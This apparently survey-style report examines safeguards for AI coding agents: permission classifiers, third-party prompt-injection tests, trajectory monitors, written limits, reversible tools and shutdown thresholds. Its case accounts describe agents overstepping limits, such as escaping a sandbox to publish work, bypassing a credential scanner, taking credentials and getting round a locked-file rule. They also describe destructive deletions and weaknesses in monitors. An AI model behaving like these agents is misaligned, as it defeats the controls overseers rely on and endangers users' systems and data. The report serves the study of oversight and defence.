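Users can also tighten or relax the review through what they write in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the user lifts the ban. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space and may drop the message that contained the ban. The documentation recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

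### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic ran the first tests of the classifier and published the results in March 2026. The table below includes intervals calculated from Anthropic's rounded rates using Wilson's method, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty in a percentage. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the number of cases.

| Test set | Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
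|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| Artificially generated data leaks | 1,000 | Leak missed | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |

If the classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, its true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. The rate is also uncertain because the test leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards.

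The second stage reduces interruptions but also makes the system somewhat less safe. Of the actions that the first stage flags, it allows about 95 per cent of the harmless ones and about 11 per cent of the overeager ones. Without it, the first stage would wrongly block about 17 of every 200 harmless actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project's code), and the agent then tries to overwrite the project's history on the server. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this with better instructions but found none whose benefits outweighed their drawbacks.

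According to the documentation, an approval now counts only if the user names the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Anthropic has also moved the classifier to a newer model and given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The August results don't include a new miss rate for real overeager actions, so the effect of these changes on the 17 per cent miss rate is unknown.

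When harmful actions are rare, most blocks can be mistakes even if the false positive rate is low. At Anthropic's rates, if 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. Users who get used to overruling wrong blocks might become as careless about blocks as they already are about prompts.

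### Wrong blocks over a long run

Small error rates add up over a long run. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in 200 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 ≈ 0.55

or about 55 per cent. Across the interval for the false positive rate, the chance runs from about 45 to 66 per cent.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. If the classifier has no record that a company owns a server, it may block every attempt to use it. Wrong blocks would then cluster in a few runs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that about 10 per cent of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 at Gusto, a software company, contained a block of any kind. Clustering would help to explain why this figure is so far below 55 per cent, but so would sessions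 with fewer than 200 actions.

After a wrong block, the agent can look for another route, so it usually needs only one retry. If every wrong block ended the session, more than half of all 200-action runs would fail because of wrong blocks.

### Tests by others

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic, which reported their results in August. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On one set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

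Trajectory Labs tested 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer, so the test shows little about how much auto mode helps. It is more informative about the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with the reviewer on. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

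Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions, a model grader found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, and the sample contains only flagged sessions, so other differences between the groups could account for some of the gap.

Independent researchers have reported less encouraging results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's intention was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something in these tests were file edits that skipped the classifier by design. A classifier's miss rate counts only the actions that reach the classifier, so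 the rate can make the whole system look safer than it is.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks from SABER, a benchmark of reasonable requests that cause harm if carried out carelessly. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of tasks with auto mode and 19.7 per cent without approval. On a second benchmark, which the researchers built themselves and which hides harmful behaviour inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run, the rates were 62.7 per cent with auto mode and 71.6 per cent without approval. The agent was a GLM model from China and the classifier was an OpenAI model, so the study tested auto mode's design rather than Anthropic's product. The runs without approval also used a different harness, which may account for part of the difference in harm rates.

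### Reviewing effects instead of commands

The second benchmark shows that a reviewer can't always tell from a command's text alone whether it is safe to run. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project, it deletes only files that the build can recreate. In another, it deletes the source code because a file in that project defines the command differently.

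Their alternative, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace and runs the command there, with network access switched off. It records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. A language model then compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

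In Claude Code, with the same agent and reviewing model, Caper reduced harm from auto mode's 14.8 per cent to 10.0 per cent on SABER, and from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent on the second benchmark. Each dangerous task in the second benchmark also had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8 per cent of these twins without the report of effects and 1.0 per cent with it. Asking the model to predict the effects from the code also prevented most of the harm, but the model still blocked 61.8 per cent of the twins.

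Caper suits shell commands in a closed workspace, where the software can reverse every change. It could not test the feedback agent's email by actually sending it, because nobody can recall a sent message. Wu and colleagues suggest routing such traffic to a substitute that records the request without passing it on, which would let the reviewer read the email before it was sent. Their benchmarks contain no attacker who adapts to Caper, for example by writing a program that is harmless during the trial and does damage later.

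### Keeping people for the most serious actions

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and some of its customers do. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call himself. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. With the same setting, the feedback agent would need a person's approval before sending its summary.

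People may read each prompt more carefully when they see fewer of them, but the 1,053-person test gives only modest support for this. Testers who had answered few prompts still approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands. The study did not measure how well an engineer would do after deliberately switching to manual review for a risky job, which is a different situation from meeting an unexpected prompt.

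### From single actions to whole trajectories

Auto mode's classifier receives earlier tool calls, but it decides only whether the next action may run. An agent that keeps trying gets several chances. If each attempt at a forbidden step had an independent 17 per cent chance of being allowed, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43 per cent of the time. The real figure may be lower because similar attempts probably produce similar verdicts. A monitor that follows the whole trajectory can detect a run of blocked attempts, which is a warning sign.

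OpenAI built such a monitor for the coding agents its own employees use. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 reads the full record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning and the results of its tool calls. It grades the severity of any problem within 30 minutes of the session's end and alerts OpenAI's safety and security staff to possible problems. The monitor therefore has much more evidence than auto mode's classifier, but it reviews actions too late to stop them. The agent's arguments can also sway the monitor, which auto mode's design prevents.

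In about five months, OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming. IT Brief UK gives the same counts.

In one of the moderate cases, an agent that could not log in to Slack took credentials from elsewhere on the machine. In another, an agent met an access restriction and tried several ways around it before finding a permitted solution. Late review can prevent future incidents even when it can't undo the one it finds. In the second case, OpenAI found that its own instructions had inadvertently encouraged the agent, and rewriting them made this behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

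The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not. But employees tend to report conspicuous problems, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor detects subtle ones. OpenAI says it cannot yet estimate the share of problems the monitor misses in ordinary use. In a test where an agent tried to sabotage code secretly, the monitor caught every attempt, though OpenAI considers that test unrealistically easy.

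A 30-minute delay matters less for slow harms, such as the gradual corruption of training data, but it matters a great deal for the feedback agent, whose email would have gone out long before any alert. OpenAI plans to add a version that can block the riskiest actions before they run.

### What a more persistent model exposed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with an internal model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models tended to stop and return to the user. OpenAI's usual tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company noticed it during limited internal use and suspended access to the model.

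In one case, a model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions. After an hour of trying, it found a weakness in its sandbox and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later records cite it.

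In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then found a way past the scanner, and said openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that this was its purpose. As with the feedback agent's leak, a check on single steps could miss the problem, but a reader of the full record would have found the stated intention.

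OpenAI made several changes before restoring limited access. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better, since its models had been getting worse at this as runs grew longer. It also gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done. A new monitor follows the agent's trajectory as it works, and can pause the session and ask the user to review it. The user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

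To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and that all the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gives no counts. The model did not always repeat its earlier behavior in these replays, so a replay without an incident may have had no bad action to catch.

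OpenAI's low-severity label also deserves some caution. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model explored other running machines without good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. The monitor did not stop either case, and both caused little damage partly because the actions failed.

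As of 20 July, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often, but has not published a false positive rate. Because OpenAI changed the model's training and its monitoring together, it is unclear from this period how much of the improvement came from the monitor.

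## Building risk awareness into the agent and its tools

Permissions and reviewers screen the actions an agent proposes. A more careful agent proposes fewer harmful actions, and well-designed tools make the remaining ones easier to reverse. Developers can change the agent's written instructions, its training, the objective it optimises and its tools.

### Written instructions

The easiest method is to write the limits down, either in the user's request or in a project file that the harness adds to the prompt. Otherwise, the agent has to guess what they are. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

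The researchers wrote two versions of each task, identical except that one stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code never overstepped when given this statement, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs without it. That figure is imprecise, because the reported significance level implies only about 13 such runs out of 76, but a larger test with 500 scenarios and several models found similar increases of 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points when the statement was left out. Clear limits therefore help a great deal, but users seldom write them, so a safety test that spells them out will make agents look more careful than they are in ordinary use.

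Some models break even a clear rule. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model simulate the user and the computer from that point. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that was locked against changes. The three models they tested tried to get around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably have mistaken the lock for a fault, so the researchers added a project rule against editing locked files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then made no attempts in 100 sessions, though their true rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still tried to get around the lock in 13 sessions. In one of them, it described the rule in its reasoning as a hard constraint and then looked for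 a way around it.

Agents also take actions that the user never requested. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions about the code. The models still edited files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions, and Kimi K3 again did so most often. A manual check found that some of these edits changed only comments or documentation and so could not have broken anything.

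A written rule covers only what its writer foresaw. It also stops working if the harness drops the message that contains it, which can happen when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

### Stopping and asking

Since no set of instructions covers every case, an agent also has to recognise when it should stop and ask. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair was ready to carry out, while the other differed in a single detail that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing piece of information, a failed tool or contradictory records. A model got credit for a pair only if it carried out the first task and refused or asked about the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

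The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On average, the models handled 80.6 per cent of sound tasks correctly but only 59.1 per cent of flawed ones. Individual models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7 per cent of the sound tasks and 43.6 per cent of the flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5 per cent of the sound tasks and 79.0 per cent of the flawed ones. A company that chose Gemini 3 Flash over Claude Opus 4.7 would have less unfinished work but more unwanted actions.

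The models were no more careful when a task involved making a change, such as a payment or a deletion. They correctly held back on 58.5 per cent of flawed tasks of this kind, compared with 61.8 per cent of those that required only a report. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

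In 74 per cent of the failures that arose during a run, a tool had already returned the warning sign and the agent carried on, so more information would not have prevented them. But the headline scores overstate how dangerous the agents were. In 17.8 per cent of the flawed tasks, the agent took no harmful action but did not say that it was stopping, which the benchmark counts as a failure. Newer models than those tested may also do better.

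Models find it hard to identify the risky step even when they read the record afterwards. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on records of runs with no attacker, in which the agent might, for example, have transferred money without confirming the account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 80 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but about 36 at finding the risky steps and naming the exact type of error, even though a location within three steps of the right one counted as correct. To ask at the right moment, an agent has to recognise the specific risky step before taking it.

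A harness can make up for some of this by pausing the agent. Qu and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs in OpenHands, a harness that asks the user whether to continue, and in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs in three harnesses that were more permissive. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the harness. The tests ran with automatic permission checks switched off, so they don't show how OpenHands compares with a system such as auto mode.

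### Safety training

Training can make an agent habitually careful without a written reminder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered changes the user had made during a run. OpenAI addressed this through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. A simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward if it left them alone. OpenAI also added a prompt instructing its coding agent to ask the user about conflicts before continuing.

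GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for the previous model, according to a copy of the results on the website OwnYourAI. If the score is the share of cases in which the model behaved safely, failures fell by half, from 24 to 12 per cent. OpenAI designed the training and the test around the same behaviour, so the improvement may be smaller for other kinds of destructive action.

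Later training can weaken such habits, because developers also reward models for completing tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this in ToolEmu, a test in which one language model imitates the tools and another grades the agent. After further training for helpfulness, the agents kept 84 per cent of the gains from safety training. However, the paper also cites earlier work in which deliberate attacks got around a model's safety training by training it on a small number of hostile examples.

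Developers can also train a model on the delayed effects of its recommendations. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, simulated how a model's advice might spread through society and used the results in training. Performance improved by more than 20 per cent on 100 scenarios in which harmless-looking requests led to indirect harm. However, the scenarios tested only advice, and an agent trained this way may still make direct errors, such as deleting the wrong folder.

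### What the agent optimises

The score that training tries to improve determines how an agent treats rare disasters. Researchers often describe the problem as a Markov decision process, in which a task is a series of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for harmful steps and a limit on the expected total. In the form given by *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), the agent looks for a way of choosing actions that will

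maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ β

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, c is the cost and β is the limit. The discount γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over many runs.

The feedback agent might receive a reward of 1 for delivering its summary and a cost of 1 for each customer record that leaves the company. With β set at 0.01 and no discount, the agent could leak at most one record per 100 runs on average. Extra reward cannot justify exceeding this limit, whereas an ordinary penalty subtracts the cost from the reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh any harm.

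A limit on every output would be safer than a limit on the average, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that such a limit is hard to train into a neural network, so researchers commonly limit the expected cost instead. Others have used the same framework in different settings. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) treats a model's choice of words as the actions, and *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies a safety budget while the model is running. In robotics, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, a method that trains robots to complete tasks within set limits on several kinds of harm.

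A plan with a low average loss can still carry a small risk of a very large one. Suppose plan A always loses 10 minutes of work, while plan B has a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 minutes and otherwise loses nothing. Both lose 10 minutes on average, so a limit on expected loss would allow both or neither.

A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a bad outcome. For example, the designer might require

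P(loss > 100 minutes) ≤ 0.5%

Plan A meets this condition and plan B does not. But a chance constraint does not account for how bad an outcome is once it crosses the threshold, so a plan with a 0.4 per cent chance of destroying a year's work would also meet it.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of losses by averaging over only the worst cases. The designer chooses what share of cases to include. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* notes that CVaR can replace expected cost in the constraint to cover rare events.

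| Measure | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Chance of losing more than 100 minutes | 0% | 1% |
| Average over the worst 5% of cases | 10 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Average over the worst 1% of cases | 10 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

The worst cases are also the hardest to estimate. A thousand practice runs of plan B would include only about 10 disasters, and a thousand runs of a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster would probably include none. An objective also covers only the harms its designer thought to record. If the feedback agent is penalized for emailing outsiders but not for uploading files to a public site, its training does not discourage the upload.

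*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) applies a related trade-off to single decisions. Its system, SURE-Act, adds a controller to an existing agent, with options that include asking the user and committing to an irreversible step. To train the controller, the researchers restart the agent from the same saved situation, try different options and record what happens. The controller then values each option as

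chance of success − λ × cost − η × chance of an unauthorised irreversible action

where λ and η are weights. In a hypothetical case, going ahead has a 95 per cent chance of success and a 2 per cent chance of being an unauthorised irreversible action. Asking first has a 93 per cent chance of success, carries no such risk and costs 0.05 for the interruption. Asking is then worth 0.88 and going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.02η, so the controller asks only if η is above 3.5. In other words, the designer must consider one unauthorised irreversible action worse than three and a half failed tasks. An operator who sets an alarm level from the costs of errors has to make the same kind of judgement.

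### Tools that make mistakes reversible

Careful tool design can reduce the damage when an agent is confident but wrong. In a dry run, a tool reports what it would do without doing it. A staging system is a copy of the live one, where the agent can make changes without affecting customers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, requires a sandbox, imitation services or dry runs for training any web agent that can take real actions. The agent reaches the live system only in production, with limits on its scope and speed and a person's approval for risky actions. An action that succeeds in rehearsal may still fail in production, because the live system may differ from the copy or change before the agent acts.

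A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state, and delayed deletion moves an item to a holding area for a set period before erasing it. Both work only if the agent can't reach what they save. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which a coding agent erased the live database of the company PocketOS and the backup stored on the same volume. Delayed deletion can fail in the same way if the agent can empty the holding area.

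For these protections to guide approvals, the harness must be able to identify which actions they cover. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a risk label for each tool, from R0 for tools that only read to R4 for actions such as disclosing data. R1 means that the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and R2 means that a small difference, which the user accepts, will remain. A tool gets R3 by default if its maker marks it as destructive but its effects stay within one system. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4 and asks for approval for any tool rated R2 or higher.

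An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. It also can't do so if an outsider has already seen or acted on the change. An audit log may provide the record, but the agent may still be unable to restore anything.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools and rated 115 of them R4. Labels like these depend heavily on judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Through testing, they also found an error in the R1 label for committing code to a project's history. If the agent was partway through merging two versions, the documented way to undo the commit did not restore the unfinished merge.

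The labels helped catch more attacks in recorded runs from two benchmarks. A simple rule that asked for approval before any change would have stopped the harmful action in 18 of 29 successful attacks, while the labelled system would have stopped all 29. It would have caught the other 11 because, once the agent had read any data, it treated opening a web page as a possible way to send that data out. However, the labels did not reduce approval requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simple rule would have asked for approval 1,895 times and the labelled system 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run in both cases.

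### Recovery after harm

Recovery has to deal with both the agent's memory and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on other systems. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting the agent's information does not repair what the agent has already changed. Restoring only the system may leave the agent believing that a file it created still exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together, and keeps a memory of the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

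Undoing an agent's change can erase work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the whole file erased the later change. Merging the two sets of changes preserved work in separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

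When an agent cannot exactly restore the earlier state, it can compensate for an action, for example by refunding a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two earlier systems that plan for or carry out recovery. SagaLLM plans a compensating action for each step in advance and runs those actions in reverse order if the task fails, while STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them. POLAR itself prepares a recovery plan that a reviewer can inspect before approving the action. The tested version checks the plan against the current state of the system but does not simulate the full state that the action would leave behind.

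Some actions cannot be undone. If the feedback agent emails customer records to an outsider, deleting the sent message does not delete the recipient's copy or erase their memory of what they read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give R4 to any action meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The same is true of a public post that people have seen. If an agent exposes a password, the company can replace it but cannot take back data that someone copied in the meantime. A mail system that holds outgoing messages for ten minutes would give the company a chance to cancel the feedback agent's email.

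There is little evidence about how well recovery works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information was corrupted, or what resources it required.

### When caution and judgement fail together

An agent's caution comes from the same model as its judgement, so one mistake can make both fail. An agent that wrongly believes a folder contains only temporary files has no reason to hesitate before deleting it. Adding a second agent does not necessarily help. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by Matt Shumer, an AI investor, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in his home directory during a clean-up. A sub-agent assigned to review the work reportedly issued the deletion command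 after filling in the directory's location wrongly.

OpenAI's account of such deletions also shows why the agent's own caution is not enough protection. The head of OpenAI's Codex team said the deletions almost always happened when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automatic review, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. A sandbox that blocked access to the home directory would have stopped the command no matter how confident the agent was.

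Defenders of built-in caution can reply that it is useful even if it misses some mistakes, because it leaves fewer harmful actions for external checks to catch. The experiments with written limits support this. In the locked-file test, one project rule cut two models' bypasses from around 90 in 100 sessions to none, which would leave far fewer for a reviewer to stop.

However, training may reduce harm by less than it reduces the number of harmful actions the agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 8 obviously harmful actions and 2 subtly harmful ones, and external checks miss 5 per cent of the obvious actions and 80 per cent of the subtle ones. On average, 2 harmful actions get through. If training then prevents 6 of the obvious actions but neither of the subtle ones, the number of harmful actions proposed falls by 60 per cent, from 10 to 4, but the average number that get through falls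 by only 15 per cent, from 2 to 1.7. Reducing the harm much further would require training that prevents the subtle actions or checks that catch them.

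## Responses triggered by thresholds

A threshold-based response is triggered when a measurement of the agent's present or past behaviour crosses a set limit. Operators keep some measurements outside the model because an agent that misjudges a task may also misjudge when to be careful. For example, a harness could allow the feedback agent 200 database queries per run and pause it before the 201st, regardless of the agent's own assessment of its task.

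### What operators can measure

Some measurements are exact counts, while others are estimates of how unusual or risky an action looks. The limits below are invented examples for the feedback agent, and each would still allow some kind of harm.

| Measurement | Example limit | Harm that stays under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | One email per task | One email with every record attached |
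| Spending | $20 of computing per run | A leak, which costs almost nothing to carry out |
| Request rate | 30 database queries a minute | Slow copying over several hours |
| Files changed | 10 per run | Overwriting the only copy of an important file |
| Departure from a baseline | First use of a new mail service | A leak through the usual service |
| Classifier's risk score | 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 | An action that the classifier misreads |

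Limits on counts can cap the loss from a harmful action, though counts are little help in identifying one. If the agent can read only 100 customer records per run, one leak can expose at most 100 customers. Limits can also end runs that have stopped making progress. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trapped an agent in a loop five times. An automatic cut-off ended the run after 10 steps each time, compared with 30 steps without it.

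Ariel Assaraf, who runs Coralogix, a company that builds guardrails for agents, argues that an agent can look healthy by the usual measures, such as error rates, while making terrible decisions. In the Help Net Security interview *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, he recommends also tracking retries, rollbacks and human corrections.

### From a warning to a shutdown

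The mildest response is to record the event or warn the agent. A stronger one pauses the run until a person decides, as Claude Code does when it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. The harness can also roll the agent back to an earlier point, revoke its credentials or shut it down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the choice between these responses as an open research question. It suggests that limits might work better if they accounted for how critical the task is, whether the action is reversible and how much risk the session has accumulated.

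The right response also depends on the cause of the failure. Dubey rolled back 55 runs that had produced wrong answers and let the agent try again. Retrying alone fixed 16 per cent of them, and retrying after telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45 per cent. When the tool was broken, retrying returned the same broken result, so it was better to end the run quickly.

In September 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, and Amazon's cloud business AWS issued guidance on containing agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, the guidance calls for four kinds of containment at once:

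- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions
- block outgoing network connections
- disable its tools and freeze its state
- restrict access to data and record more detail in the logs

One measure alone might not fully contain the agent. Stopping the feedback agent's program would not cancel an access token it had already passed to a sub-agent, and cancelling the token would not stop the sub-agent from sending out data it had already downloaded. Freezing the agent's state also preserves evidence of what happened.

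The guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a limit, without waiting for a person to confirm. It reasons that an agent, unlike a person, will not stop to reconsider after a warning. This is too sweeping, since agents in auto mode usually find a safer route after a block, and Dubey's agents often corrected themselves when told which check they had failed. A better argument for circuit breakers is that an agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes a person needs to respond. But an automatic shutdown can also cause damage, for example by stopping an agent halfway through moving a database. AWS's *Agentic security* therefore recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving other cases to human judgement.

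### Setting the limit from costs

An operator can work out when to intervene by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, C_FP the cost of a needless intervention and C_FN the cost of a miss. Intervening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the operator pays C_FP only if the action was harmless. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Intervening is cheaper when

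p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In a hypothetical case, a leak by the feedback agent would cost $50,000 and a needless pause would waste $20 of an employee's time. The operator should then pause the agent whenever the chance of a leak exceeds 20 / 50,020, or about 0.04 per cent. If a needless shutdown would lose $2,000 worth of work, the threshold for a shutdown is about 3.8 per cent. The formula therefore sets a higher threshold for a more disruptive response.

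This calculation assumes that the intervention always prevents the loss. If the person who reviews a paused action stops only a share r of harmful actions, C_FN in the formula becomes r × C_FN. If r is 13.6 per cent, the share that Anthropic's testers stopped, the limit for a pause rises to about 0.3 per cent, because a pause that seldom prevents harm is worth less.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applied unequal penalties to decisions about 125 actions by coding agents: 1 point for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. By the formula, these penalties put the threshold at about a 17 per cent chance that an action needs approval, or a 2 per cent chance that it should never run. A language model scored the ambiguous actions, and the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to a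 person. However, two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous and many of the rest were chosen to look alarming, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary work. Turan also notes that a smaller penalty for the worst actions would have changed the result.

The formula requires a true probability, but many risk scores only rank actions by risk. A score is calibrated if, among all the actions that receive a score of 0.1, about one in ten is harmful. A score that is calibrated on one set of actions may not be calibrated on another where harm is more or less common. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on test data in which half the actions are attacks. Among test actions that score 0.9, nine are harmful for every harmless one. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful in real use, and nothing else changes, an action with the same score has about a 0.09 per cent probability of being harmful.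 An operator who treated 0.9 as the probability of harm would shut the agent down, although the true probability is far below the 3.8 per cent limit.

### When harm is rare

The same arithmetic applies to alarms. Imagine a monitor that detects 90 per cent of harmful actions and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms are real. In general, if π is the share of actions that are harmful,

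share of alarms that are real = (π × detection rate) / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Computer security researchers have long known this as the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalizing it and cites a large security operation where only about 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

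Tests of agent monitors tend to hide how often false alarms would occur in practice, because the tests contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test samples. One of the detectors they trained on simulated agent runs scored a randomly chosen hijacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless run 87.9 per cent of the time. But if 2 per cent of runs were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every real one. About 12 per cent of alarms would be real if all the harmless runs were routine, and about 4 per cent if they were all hard to tell from attacks.

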